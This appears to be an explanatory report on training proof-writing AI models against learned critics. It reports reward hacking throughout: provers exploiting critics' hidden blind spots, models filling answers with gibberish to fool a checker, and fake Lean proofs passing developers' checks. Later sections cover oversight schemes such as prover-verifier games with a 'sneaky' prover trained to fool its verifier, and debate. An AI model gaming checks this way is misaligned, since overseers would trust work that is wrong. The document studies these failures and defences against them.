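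*AdvancedMathBench* requires a proof to pass several readings. This is affordable, since one of Grayzel's open models cost about a sixth of a US cent per proof. If a critic misses the flaw in a proof with probability b on each reading, and its misses are independent, the proof passes k readings with probability b^k. With b = 0.10, the probability of passing three readings is one in a thousand.

The calculation fails for hidden flaws, which the critic misses however often it reads the proof. Let h be the share of flawed proofs with a hidden flaw. As k grows, the critic eventually catches the others, but these always pass. The share of accepted proofs that are wrong then approaches

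(1 − p)h / (pa + (1 − p)h)

where a is now the share of correct proofs that survive all the readings. Suppose that h is 2%, one submitted proof in ten is correct, and a is 0.9. Among 1,000 submitted proofs, the critic accepts 90 correct ones and 18 with hidden flaws. So 18 of the 108 accepted proofs, or 17%, are wrong however many more readings it does.

The table shows how quickly the benefit runs out, assuming that each reading misses a tenth of the flaws the critic can catch and that a is 0.9.

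| Readings | Accepted proofs that are wrong, with no hidden flaws | The same, with hidden flaws in 2% of flawed proofs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 54% |
| 2 | 9% | 23% |
| 3 | 1% | 17.3% |
| 8 | almost none | 16.7% |

Assuming that *a* stays constant favors the critic, because each extra reading is another chance to reject a correct proof. If *a* fell to 0.6, 23% of the approved proofs would be wrong. More readings after the first few could therefore make the critic's approval less reliable.

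The best evidence on real critics comes from *AdvancedMathBench*, which had its specially trained critic read each proof eight times. On a single reading, the critic accepted 23% of the flawed proofs in a held-out set. If its misses were independent, fewer than one flawed proof in 100,000 would be accepted on all eight readings, but 15% were. The simplest explanation is that most of the flaws the critic missed on one reading were ones it nearly always missed. The acceptance rate for correct proofs fell only from 81% on one reading to 79% on all eight, so the critic mostly rejected the same correct proofs each time.

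The 15% is a rough figure because the held-out set had only 94 proofs. It is also hard to apply elsewhere because of how the researchers selected the proofs. They chose plausible proofs that were difficult to judge, which probably raises the figure. But they selected them using the same model that they later trained into the critic, and discarded proofs on which its verdicts did not vary. That would have removed many proofs with flaws that the model always missed, and those flaws matter most here.

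A different model, or the same model with different instructions, may catch a flaw that one critic misses. Naik and colleagues tested twelve sets of instructions on 140 flawed proofs from IMO-GradingBench. GPT-OSS-120B identified the error in 108 proofs with the strictest set, and in 137 with at least one of the twelve sets. This result is optimistic because they had revised the instructions until they worked on these same proofs. Some sets also led to the rejection of more than a third of correct proofs, so requiring a proof to pass all twelve would be impractical. Their final method uses a revised set of twelve checks and accepts a proof that passes at least eight. It raised the smaller models' balanced accuracy by up to 9.1%.

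Adding another model helps only if it catches errors that the others miss. On 600 solutions that Grayzel held out, requiring Gemma's approval in addition to DeepSeek's and GPT-OSS's changed no verdicts. Gemma was the most lenient of the three and accepted every solution that the other two both accepted.

Separate checks by models can wrongly accept the same proof. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's Nemotron system won a gold medal at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad with 30 points out of 42. All six of its proofs had passed the system's own final checks, but the official graders gave full marks to only four, and one point each to the proofs for Problems 3 and 6. An independent jury of models had also credited those two proofs, and the developers attributed this to a "shared blind spot" in checking by models. The system had chosen the proofs because its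 own critic rated them highly, so this was a harder test than a fixed benchmark and closer to how developers use critics in practice.

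## What happens when a prover is trained to satisfy a critic?

The error rates in the previous section come from fixed sets of proofs. Training a prover on a critic's scores changes the proofs the critic judges, so a flaw that the critic misses and that was rare in the test set can become common in the prover's output. The critic's error rate then rises even though the critic has not changed.

### A critic that is right 96% of the time

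Suppose a prover attempts a hard problem many times. Of its proofs, 1% are correct, 4% have hidden flaws that the critic always misses, and 95% have flaws that the critic always detects. The critic accepts the correct proofs and the ones with hidden flaws, so the average reward is 5%. The critic judges 96% of the proofs correctly. It accepts only 4 of every 99 flawed proofs, a lower rate than almost any critic achieved in the benchmarks above.

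Now suppose training multiplies the probability of every accepted proof by the same factor w, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 100%. The reward becomes 5w/(5w + 95), and the share of correct proofs becomes w/(5w + 95).

| w | Average reward | Correct proofs | Proofs with hidden flaws | Critic's verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (before training) | 5% | 1% | 4% | 96% |
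| 10 | 34% | 7% | 28% | 72% |
| 100 | 84% | 17% | 67% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 98% | 19.6% | 78.5% | 21.5% |
| No limit | 100% | 20% | 80% | 20% |

Training has made the prover twenty times as likely to write a correct proof, but four out of five of its proofs are still wrong. The critic gives a correct proof and a proof with a hidden flaw the same reward, so someone who watched only the reward would conclude that the prover had mastered the problem. For the same reason, more training on the same critic cannot help.

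If a share c of the proofs are correct at the start and a share h have hidden flaws, the share of correct proofs can rise to at most c/(c + h). The next table shows this limit for different values of c, with h fixed at 4%.

| Correct proofs at the start | Reward at the start | Correct proofs after long training |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 44% | 91% |
| 1% | 5% | 20% |
| 0.1% | 4.1% | 2.4% |
| 0.01% | 4.01% | 0.25% |
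| None | 4% | None |

The reward ends near 100% in every row. The critic's blind spot does little damage on problems the prover can often solve, but nearly everything the prover learns to write is wrong on problems at the edge of its ability. The starting reward is almost the same for a problem it solves once in a thousand attempts as for a false theorem.

These figures assume that training raises the probability of every accepted proof by the same factor, which keeps the ratio of correct proofs to proofs with hidden flaws at one to four. Real training may not preserve that ratio.

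### Does the mix of accepted proofs stay the same?

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when the mix gets worse. (RLVR is reinforcement learning in which an automated check supplies the reward.) They model training as a smooth process that always moves the model's parameters in the direction that raises the average reward fastest, and they assume that the checker never rejects a correct answer. Let q be the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Then q grows exactly when

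(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q |s_H − s_G|² > 0

Here s_G is the direction in which to move the parameters to make correct answers more likely, and s_H and s_N are the corresponding directions for wrongly accepted answers and rejected answers.

The term containing q is never negative. Training shifts the parameters towards wrong answers that already receive much of the reward, and this shift grows with q. The other term can have either sign. It is positive if the change that separates correct answers from rejected ones also favours wrongly accepted answers over correct ones. A change towards a fluent, confident style might do this if that style were more common in correct proofs than in rejected ones, and most common in proofs with hidden flaws. The term is negative if learning to write correct proofs makes the model less prone to hidden flaws.

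A small case shows how far the result can differ from 20%. The prover can write only three proofs of a problem: one correct, one with a hidden flaw and one with a detectable flaw. Each proof has its own adjustable parameter. The left side of the inequality is then 2q − 1. With the starting shares from the example, q is 0.8, which makes the expression positive, so the proof with the hidden flaw gains on the correct one from the first step. Correctness climbs from 1% to a peak of about 3.4%, when the reward is a little over 50%, and then falls towards zero while the reward keeps rising to 100%. The proof with the hidden flaw comes to dominate because the prover writes it more often, so it receives more reward. If the correct proof had been the more common of the two at the start, it would have dominated instead.

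A real prover uses the same parameters for all its proofs, so what it learns from easy problems may help it on hard ones. Correctness could therefore end well above the example's 20%, which is a reference point rather than a forecast.

Researchers already knew that true quality can rise and then fall as a reward keeps increasing. In 2023 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied this effect, which they called overoptimisation, in models trained on human preferences. According to *RubricArmor* (2026), they found that optimising a learned reward model beyond a certain point lowers the score given by a separate "gold" reward model. Using a model as the gold standard let them measure the decline without paying people to grade every answer.

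### Random and systematic error

The same error rate would do little harm if the critic made its mistakes at random. Suppose it accepts any flawed proof with probability 4/99, independently on each check. Before training, the prover again earns an average reward of 5%. But a correct proof always earns 1, while a flawed one earns 0.04 on average, so training favours correct proofs and pushes their share towards 100%.

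If a critic accepts each correct proof with probability a and each flawed proof with probability b, correct proofs receive more reward on average whenever a is larger than b. *Rate or Fate* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) develops a theory of training under such errors and finds a sharp transition at a = b. The model can still learn the task when a is larger, though more slowly, but training makes it worse when b is larger.

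A critic's systematic errors depend on what the proof contains. In the extreme case, the critic misses a hidden flaw every time, so the proof always earns the full reward and further attempts do not average the error away.

The best-known defence of imperfect rewards concerns random error. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained models to write short Python programs and scored them by running tests. In their main experiment, they selected each problem for corruption with probability p and reversed every test result for the model's attempts at it. With p up to 20%, the trained model's score stayed within about one percentage point of the 89% it reached with clean rewards. It fell by about two points at 30% and substantially at 40%. The uncertainty is larger than the differences at 20% and 30%, because at 20% the data are compatible with a loss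 of almost three points.

The training method explains much of this tolerance. It compares attempts at the same problem, so reversing all the results turns each attempt's advantage A into −A. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is (1 − p)A − pA, or (1 − 2p)A. At 20% corruption the average is 0.6A, so training still pushes the prover in the right direction, but more weakly. At 50% the average is zero, so there is no push in either direction.

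Plesner and colleagues redrew the corruption each time a problem came up, and they say these experiments do not model persistent blind spots. They also replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. The model being trained started at 49% and reached a best score of 90% with the real tests, 87% with a 30-billion-parameter judge, and 70% with a 4-billion-parameter judge. These are single runs, so the results are suggestive at most.

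Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared false accepts with false rejects. They trained models to add and subtract decimal numbers, a task with exact answers, and deliberately added errors to the checker. Random errors only delayed learning. So did systematic false rejects, because the model learned to avoid whatever triggered them. Systematic false accepts did more lasting damage. A checker that accepted answers close to the right one was accepting nearly all of the model's wrong answers by about the fiftieth training step, and the model stopped improving. When the checker accepted any answer containing a particular word, the result depended on the word. With one word, which had little connection with the arithmetic, the model levelled off below its potential. Another word led the model to imitate computer code and make up the result, and its accuracy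 fell almost to zero.

The checker's initial error rate did not predict whether training would plateau or collapse. Egashira and colleagues found that one pattern of errors caused collapse, while a similar pattern with a higher error rate caused only a plateau.

Proof critics appear to make mostly systematic errors. In *AdvancedMathBench*, most of the flaws missed in one reading were missed in all eight. We can therefore infer little about training a prover on such a critic from the tolerance that Plesner and colleagues measured.

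### A more accurate checker that was easier to exploit

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* that improving a checker's test scores can make it a worse reward for training. Their checkers compared a model's final answer with a known one, which should be much easier than reading a proof.

Programs that apply fixed rules were right more than 99% of the time when they accepted an answer, but they rejected 14% of correct answers, often because the answer was in an unusual form. So Huang and colleagues used a small language model to recheck the answers that the rules rejected. Fine-tuning that model for the task raised the share of correct answers it accepted among these answers from 49% to 62%, and the share of its acceptances that were right from 68% to 73%.

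They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model with each checker as the reward. At each saved stage of training, they sampled 1,000 problems and had the much larger GPT-4o judge the model's answers. GPT-4o's judgments had agreed closely with two people's on a sample of 200. When the original small model was the checker, the reward stayed close to GPT-4o's verdicts. With the fine-tuned checker, the two diverged after about 450 steps. The reward rose sharply while the trained model filled its answers with stray symbols or long stretches of gibberish, and its accuracy then collapsed.

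The hacked run's best average score across six benchmarks was 58.1%, almost the same as the 58.3% the model reached with the original checker. Someone who stopped training at the best benchmark score would have had a good model and might never have learned about the problem. But the benchmarks used known answers, and developers training on open problems have no similar way to know when to stop.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found*, offer an explanation. A model can learn to exploit a weakness only if it sometimes produces the right kind of bad answer by chance and the judge then rewards it. They call the product of these two rates the weakness's exposure:

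exposure = how often the model writes such answers × how often the judge accepts them

The researchers studied fourteen kinds of empty or misleading answer, seven judges and a small prover. The prover naturally produced these answers at a rate of only 19 in 174,760, and without planted examples it exploited no weakness within 300 training steps. The researchers therefore planted examples in its earlier training at different rates, and recorded their predictions before the main training began. The prover came to exploit a weakness in 12 of the 36 main runs. The weakness it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest acceptance rate in only six.

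They also repeated the comparison between Huang and colleagues' two checkers on hard problems. The fine-tuned checker was again more accurate (97.9% against 93.3%), but the model exploited it in all three runs and the original in only one of three. Across the four main judges, accuracy was slightly worse than chance at predicting which weaknesses a model would exploit, though four judges are too few to support a general rule.

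Every case of exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the prover had originally solved about one time in six. None occurred on problems it solved three times in four. The training method, which again compares attempts at the same problem, explains why. In a group of eight attempts of which a share q gain acceptance, each accepted attempt receives an advantage of

√(7(1 − q) / 8q)

An accepted attempt gets an advantage of 2.5 if the judge accepts one attempt in eight, but only 0.54 if it accepts six. A flawed proof that the judge accepts therefore changes the model several times as much on a hard problem as on an easy one. This makes matters worse on hard problems, where the earlier table gives the lowest ceiling on correctness.

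Crude exploits are rare, which is somewhat reassuring because a weakness that the model never finds does no harm. Hidden flaws, however, arise naturally and often, because a prover that cannot solve a problem keeps writing flawed proofs. In the 1%, 4%, 95% example, hidden flaws have an exposure of 4%, four times the rate at which correct proofs earn a reward.

### Wrong answers that convince other judges

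Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, reports a failure that resembles a hidden flaw more than easily spotted gibberish. A small model answered school arithmetic problems and judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones. Zhou then trained it to prefer answers it had accepted over those it had rejected for the same question. The model answered without extended reasoning, which kept its accuracy low.

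After two rounds of training, the judge's acceptance rate had risen from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. The original judge, held fixed, accepted more of the trained model's wrong answers than of the untrained model's, even though the trained model's were shorter on average. Those answers were cleanly laid out, and their mistakes were in the arithmetic. When Zhou instead rewarded the model for matching the known answer and changed nothing else, no such gap opened.

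Other judges also became more likely to accept wrong answers. After training, a panel of models from three developers, which accepted an answer only if all three agreed, passed 55% of the wrong answers in the most favourable run and 65% on average. The panel became even less reliable when it was used as the reward. The share of the model's wrong answers it accepted rose from 41% before that training to 73% afterwards, and the share accepted by a larger judge not used in that training rose from 56% to 85%. So adding critics, or keeping one out of training to check the others, may not expose errors that they all tend to miss.

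Zhou reduced these errors by making the judge write down its own answer before assessing the one it was given. The judge then accepted about 1% of the wrong answers, compared with 72% when Zhou only told it to recompute the result. It could solve these problems 93% of the time, but seeing someone else's answer had biased it. This method is harder to apply to proofs because two correct proofs of a theorem can have almost nothing in common, so a critic cannot simply compare its own proof with the prover's. The critic also has to be able to solve the problem. In a separate test on programming problems, a small judge that usually got its own solution wrong did slightly worse with this method.

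The gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the model's true accuracy depended on how often the model was wrong. The gap can't exceed the model's error rate, and it reaches that limit when the judge accepts every answer. With normal reasoning, the model solved more than three quarters of the problems and the gap shrank to around ten percentage points. When Zhou repeated the experiment with a model from another developer, the judge's scores inflated in only three of five runs.

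### Systematic errors that did little harm

Some persistent grading errors have had no measurable effect on what a model can do. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small models on 250 programming tasks whose standard tests accept certain wrong programs every time. Zhang trained other copies on the same tasks, but with about a hundred tests per task instead of the standard three or so. After 400 steps, the copies trained with more tests were 0.2 percentage points ahead on new tasks, and their lead was at most about 0.75 points with 95% confidence.

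The weak tests did reward bad programs. Of the 2,821 programs counted as wrongly accepted in one set of runs, Zhang found that almost half had real bugs, while the rest reflected quirks of the extra tests. But the rate of such programs stayed flat throughout training, and untrained models already wrote the same wrong programs. Training seems to have rewarded existing mistakes without making them more frequent, possibly because each gap in the tests was specific to one task, so exploiting it gave no advantage on other tasks. By contrast, a critic that overlooks a certain kind of unjustified step may overlook it in every proof. Zhang's models were also small, and the experiment doesn't show what longer training would do.

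*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) reports a case outside mathematics in which a language-model judge did no harm. A model had to explain why a set of access rules had allowed or blocked a request. A program could work out exactly which facts had decided the outcome, so the researchers had a true score for every explanation during training. They compared it with the scores from several deliberately imperfect checkers.

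One checker tested only whether the facts in an explanation were enough to settle the decision, so it did not penalise irrelevant ones. The model trained with it learned to pad its explanations, in one case listing eight facts when three mattered. The checker's reward reached 0.940 on new cases, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact score for the same number of steps raised the true score to 0.871.

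The model trained with the language-model judge did about as well as the one trained on the exact score. But the judge only identified which facts each explanation cited, and an exact calculation then turned those facts into a score. A proof critic must decide whether the reasoning is valid, and no calculation corrects it afterwards. The result shows that a learned component can be safe inside a reward when its errors rarely reverse the ranking of good and bad answers, but it is weak evidence that a model doing the whole assessment would be safe.

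### Can an audit give warning?

A sudden jump in reward during training, like the one in Huang and colleagues' experiment, may suggest reward hacking, but Moya and colleagues prove that training records cannot in general establish whether it has occurred. Suppose the prover writes the same proofs and the critic gives the same verdicts in two worlds, but every accepted proof is correct in one world and some are wrong in the other. Training uses only the verdicts, so it proceeds identically in both worlds, and no analysis of the proofs' probabilities, the rewards or the model's parameters can distinguish them. For the same reason, no adjustment based on these records alone can be guaranteed to reduce wrongly accepted proofs without also reducing correct ones.

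The theorem applies when the critic's verdicts are the only information about correctness. Moya and colleagues add information by auditing some accepted answers to learn whether they are correct, and they use the results to correct the direction of training. They prove that a strong enough correction makes wrong accepted answers less likely and correct ones more likely. In their experiment with a language model, reward rose while correctness fell, and the correction reversed the decline.

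To audit a prover, experts would read some of its accepted proofs, or someone would formalise them. A very small sample is enough to detect gross failures. If 80% of accepted proofs are wrong, the chance that four random ones are all correct is about one in six hundred. If only 5% are wrong, a sample of 59 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one bad proof. Both figures hold only if the auditor catches every flaw, and they apply to the prover at one point in training. Huang and colleagues' model behaved well for hundreds of steps, so an early audit would have found nothing wrong.

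Testing the checker before training takes fewer resources than testing it later. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends searching for wrong answers that a checker accepts, and shows that simple searches reliably find the gaps left by realistic programming mistakes. Even basic answer-checkers need such testing. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) measured a 41-point spread in reliability among widely used ones, caused mostly by how they handle spaces rather than by mathematics.

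Audits can also predict where a model will exploit weaknesses in its judge. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted how many passed the weak tests but failed the better ones. Tasks with higher counts tended to be those where more reward later went to wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Lyu and colleagues correctly predicted which weakness a model would exploit first. They then blocked one weakness in four further runs. The model exploited another each time, and they correctly predicted which one in three of the runs. Audits are less informative about what a model will do after it has learned one exploit, because it may switch to another that the judge accepts more often.

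Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often a checker prefers the worse of two answers, counting ties as half, and whether its scores are too high or too low on average. They found that, at the same rate of wrong preferences, scores that are too high do more damage. This pattern held when they varied the models and software, but the size of the damage changed, and they could not explain why.

To predict the outcome of training against a proof critic, auditors would have to measure what fraction of the proofs it accepts are correct. In the 1%, 4%, 95% example, only one in five of the proofs accepted from the untrained prover is correct. Yet the critic looks excellent by Arunkumar and colleagues' measure, which tests whether it ranks a random correct proof above a random flawed one. It does so unless the flawed proof has a hidden flaw, which produces a tie, so its error is half of 4/99, or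 about 2%. Finding how many accepted proofs are correct requires someone who can recognise a hidden flaw, whereas all the prediction studies above had an answer key, a larger set of tests or an exact calculation.

### What has happened with proofs?

There is little direct evidence about provers trained on written proofs. The most useful experiment would be to save the prover at several points in training, have experts or a proof assistant grade a sample of proofs from each, and compare those grades with the critic's. No published study appears to have done this. Developers have graded the finished prover, usually on contest problems.

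The closest evidence comes from the team member who read a sample of QED-Nano's finished proofs and saw no clear reward hacking. This evaluator found QED-Nano's proofs mostly well organised and explicit, whereas those of the model it started from often contained obvious flaws such as circular reasoning. Another small prover, Nomos-1, wrote so concisely that its mistakes were harder to see. Explicit proofs are preferable because they give a reader more to check.

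Qu and colleagues do not regard the flawed geometry proof that received full marks as deliberate reward hacking, partly because other models often tried similar approaches. That is a reasonable judgment about the model, but training with a grader that gives such proofs full marks will make them more common, whether or not the first ones were deliberate.

The contest results fit the earlier table quite well. DeepSeek's results suggest that training with a critic works on problems the prover can often solve. The two flawed proofs that got past Nemotron's final checks were for Problems 3 and 6, which are usually the hardest of the six at the International Mathematical Olympiad. One contest is too little evidence to establish a pattern, and the search for a proof may have contributed as much to these false accepts as the training did.

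Search can produce the same failure without any training. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) describes systems in which a model revises its proof in response to a grader's objections until the grader accepts a deeply flawed proof almost without reservation. The revisions remove the flaws the grader detects and leave the ones it can't. Zhou found a similar effect in programming problems just by picking the solution that a judge rated highest. With sixteen solutions, the judge's acceptance rate exceeded the true success rate by 59 percentage points, up from 20 with a single solution, and the chosen programs were hardly better than average.

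Provers trained with a proof assistant still have an incentive to exploit the reward, but the weak points are in the formal specifications and the developers' checks. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, describes models that exploited weak formal specifications. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) reports that a model trained to write Lean proofs learned to pass the developers' checks with fake proofs. The developers identified the exact loophole, repaired the check and resumed training from an earlier point, after which the prover produced a higher proportion of valid proofs. A flaw in a learned critic is harder to repair because there is no single line of code to correct. Developers have to retrain the critic on enough examples of the errors it misses, and they can't use that critic to find them.

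## Can a critic oversee a prover stronger than itself?

People who rely on critics usually hope that checking a proof is easier than finding one. If it is, a critic can judge proofs it could not have written.

Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. In 1903 Frank Nelson Cole showed an audience that the 21-digit number 2⁶⁷ − 1 is not prime by multiplying 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287 on a blackboard. Finding those factors had reportedly taken him three years of Sundays, but checking them took only one multiplication. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) describes the general pattern, in which a prover with vastly more time writes down a solution and a fast checker confirms it without further help.

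### The cost of filling gaps

Formal proofs fit this pattern well. Checking a proof with the kernel takes no insight, and the work involved depends on the proof's length and the calculations in it, not on how hard the proof was to discover.

Informal proofs fit less well, because each omitted step is a small theorem that the critic must prove for itself. Suppose one proof contains the sentence "Clearly, 2⁶¹ − 1 is prime", and another contains "Clearly, 2⁶⁷ − 1 is prime". The first claim is true and the second is false, but a reader can't tell that from the wording. In 1644 Marin Mersenne published a list of such primes that got both wrong. Édouard Lucas showed in 1876 that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is not prime, and Ivan Pervushin proved in 1883 that 2⁶¹ − 1 is. To check either claim, a reader in Mersenne's time would have needed mathematics that nobody developed for another two centuries. A computer can now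 check both instantly, but a new research proof may omit a step that is just as hard for its readers to check.

A stronger prover is harder to check, since it may omit steps that it can easily fill in but the critic can't. Suppose a sound proof omits 100 steps, and the critic can fill each gap independently with 99% probability. It will fill all of them only 37% of the time. The rest of the time, it must either reject a sound proof or accept a step it couldn't verify, and a critic that accepts unverified steps will also accept some false ones.

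On contest problems, a critic does not seem to need the prover's full strength. The smaller open models that Naik and colleagues tested were not far behind the leading ones in accuracy, though they were up to 25% less consistent when they judged the same proof again. With better instructions, one model with 35 billion parameters matched Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the harder proofs in *AdvancedMathBench*, however, the best proprietary and open models mostly scored between 60 and 65 out of 100 as critics. *AdvancedMathBench* concludes that stronger general reasoning does not necessarily make a model better at checking, so a developer can't assume that a better prover will also be a better critic.

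### Asking the prover questions

A critic that can't fill a gap could ask the prover about it, as Katz did with Wiles. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff founded the theory of such exchanges in 1985. In an interactive proof, a weak but trusted verifier questions a powerful prover that may be lying, then accepts or rejects its claim.

For example, suppose the prover claims that two large networks of dots and lines are different, meaning that no relabelling of the dots turns one into the other. The verifier may be unable to work this out alone, but it can set a test:

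1. It secretly picks one of the two networks at random.
2. It shuffles the labels and shows the result to the prover.
3. It asks which network the shuffled copy came from.

If the networks are different, a powerful prover can always answer correctly. If they are the same, the shuffled copy contains no clue, and the prover can only guess. A prover with a false claim will pass twenty rounds less than once in a million attempts.

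This protocol has the two properties that define an interactive proof:

- **Completeness:** if the claim is true, an honest prover can get the verifier to accept it.
- **Soundness:** if the claim is false, no prover can get the verifier to accept it with more than some small probability *s*.

Soundness is a worst-case guarantee. It covers every false claim and every prover, including one that knows exactly how the verifier works and has unlimited computing power. It holds because someone has proved a theorem about the verifier, and because the verifier follows its instructions exactly.

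*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) kept this guarantee by training only the prover. A small model had to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers and prove its answer to a hand-written program. For 84 and 30, the answer is 6. The proof is the pair of numbers −1 and 3, because −1 × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 also divides the left side, and therefore 6, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. The program only has to check this sum and confirm that 6 divides both numbers.

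The best version of the model gave the right answer 98.6% of the time and proved it 96% of the time. In the remaining cases the program rejected the proof, so the model's failures lost some useful answers but never led to a false accept. The model's success rate is an average over typical inputs, while the program's soundness holds for every input. Amit and colleagues point out that the same arrangement exists when a model writes Lean proofs for a kernel to check.

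### Why a trained critic loses the guarantee

Nobody has proved how a trained critic will judge every possible proof, so developers can only test it on samples. If it rejected all 10,000 flawed proofs in a test, they could be 95% confident that it accepts fewer than about 3 in 10,000 flawed proofs of that kind. But a prover could still fool it by finding a single flawed proof that the critic always accepts.

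Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, studied interactive proofs in which the verifier is also a trained model. They proved that if training found a certain kind of equilibrium between prover and verifier, the result would be a valid interactive proof. Reaching that equilibrium would require training to reduce the verifier's worst error over all inputs, but ordinary training reduces its average error. Reducing the average error is enough only under conditions that do not always hold.

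Hammond and Adam-Day also ran an experiment in which GPT-4o tried to convince the smaller GPT-4o-mini that a Python program met its specification. Half the programs contained a subtle bug, typically a change of about seven characters. The best forms of questioning raised the verifier's accuracy by about 11% over a verifier trained alone. Part of this gain may reflect a weak baseline, because a change to the training method made the verifier trained alone much more accurate. They also repeated each exchange ten times and counted the programs that the verifier got wrong every time, which is close to measuring hidden flaws. Most forms of questioning reduced that number, but not to zero. Hammond and Adam-Day warn that their methods lack the strength of the theory and should not be taken as a guarantee of safety.

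Repetition also works less well with a trained critic, which tends to repeat its mistakes when it reads the same proof eight times. In the network example, the verifier makes a fresh secret choice each round, so a lucky guess in one round does not help the prover in the next. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that human checkers do not fit the classical theory either, because the theory assumes a verifier that carries out every check exactly.

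### Prover-verifier games

If nobody can prove that a critic is sound, developers can at least train it against a prover that tries to fool it. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this at OpenAI in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, using school arithmetic problems with known answers. The prover came from the GPT-4 family, and the main verifier used about a thousandth as much compute in pretraining.

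In each round of training, the verifier first learned to predict which solutions were correct. The prover then received one of two roles at random. The "helpful" role rewarded it for convincing the verifier with correct solutions, and the "sneaky" role for convincing it with incorrect ones. The researchers added the new solutions to the verifier's training data for the next round, so a trick that had worked once was less likely to work again.

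The verifier became harder to fool over successive rounds, in that new sneaky provers needed more training to find convincing wrong solutions. A verifier one hundredth the size of the prover withstood every attack after the first round, although each attack lasted only 8,000 training steps. A verifier one thousandth the size of the prover remained vulnerable to two of the three kinds of attack until the fourth round of retraining.

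Kirchner and colleagues also asked people to judge solutions in 45 seconds each. As they trained a prover only to get the right answer, its solutions became long and eventually almost unreadable. People made nearly twice as many errors on them as on solutions from less heavily trained models, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024). The helpful prover's solutions stayed as easy to judge as the starting model's, but its accuracy improved only half as much. The researchers call this loss a legibility tax.

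Writing for a small model also helped human readers, which is encouraging. But the sneaky prover's mistakes seemed to become harder for people to spot as well, in a pilot study that the researchers describe as potentially flawed. If that finding holds up, a person would be a poor backup for a critic that a prover had learned to fool.

Training became unstable when the verifier was ten thousand times smaller than the prover. When the two were the same size, the verifier stopped becoming more robust, perhaps because the sneaky prover could predict the mistakes of a model so similar to itself. The researchers could not rule out badly chosen training settings as the cause. Still, the result is a reason for caution about systems like DeepSeekMath-V2, in which one model both writes and checks the proofs.

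Later work suggests that the legibility tax is avoidable. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) trained one model to solve problems, then a second, the translator, to rewrite its solutions in a form that a small verifier could check. The solver got 57.0% of test problems right, and its solutions scored 56.9% after translation. A single model trained roughly as Kirchner and colleagues trained theirs got 22.3%. The models were small, and Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. The translator also only had to keep the solver's final answer, so it could replace the reasoning behind it.

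Both studies identified wrong solutions by comparing final answers, which doesn't work for proofs. One way to get flawed proofs without an expert is to ask the sneaky prover to prove a statement known to be false, since every proof of it must contain an error. But a critic trained on these proofs might learn to recognise false statements instead of bad steps, and would then still accept a bad proof of a true theorem.

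### Debate and hidden errors

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way for a person to judge work too complex to read. One model defends a claim and another attacks it. The defender splits the claim into smaller ones, the attacker picks one to challenge as false, and the process repeats until the dispute is about something the person can check directly. If a proof has a million elementary steps and each round divides the disputed part into ten, six rounds narrow the dispute to a single step.

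This works if the attacker knows where the error is. In 2020 Beth Barnes described cases where the attacker doesn't know, now called the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose the defender claims that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is prime. It divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor, which it can do without knowing where a factor is. Between 1876 and 1903, an attacker could have known from Lucas's work that the claim was false, but not which range to challenge. If it guessed, it would choose wrongly nine times out of ten, and the defender would then correctly show the judge that the chosen range contains no factor. Today's computers can likewise show quickly that a number hundreds of digits long has factors, but can't find them.

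With a long informal proof, too, a critic may have good reason to think the theorem is false, such as a conflict with another result, without being able to find the mistake. Specialists were in a similar position after Simpson contradicted Kapranov and Voevodsky's theorem without identifying the faulty step.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that the attacker no longer has to find the error:

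1. The prover makes a claim, and its opponent, the estimator, gives the probability that it is true.
2. The prover splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for these, including how they depend on each other.
4. The prover chooses a subclaim whose probability it thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim.
5. A person judges the small claim that remains at the end.

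The prover gains if the final human judgement or the estimator's later probabilities show that it was right about the direction of the error, and loses otherwise.

In the 2⁶⁷ − 1 example, the estimator can assign zero probability to the number being prime and a 10% probability to its smallest factor lying in each of the ten ranges. Each claim that a particular range has no factor then has a probability of 90%. If the prover objects that 90% is too low for one of the ranges, it has a 90% chance of gaining 0.1 and a 10% chance of losing 0.9. Its average gain is zero because it can't locate the factor any better than the estimator can.

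### What the prover-estimator result assumes

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win this debate and that an honest estimator can keep a dishonest prover's average reward low. Their result depends on several assumptions:

- The honest prover can correctly answer every subclaim that may come up.
- The human judgement at the end is correct.
- The estimator can use somewhat more computing power than the prover. The extra amount grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round, so each split must be into only a few parts.
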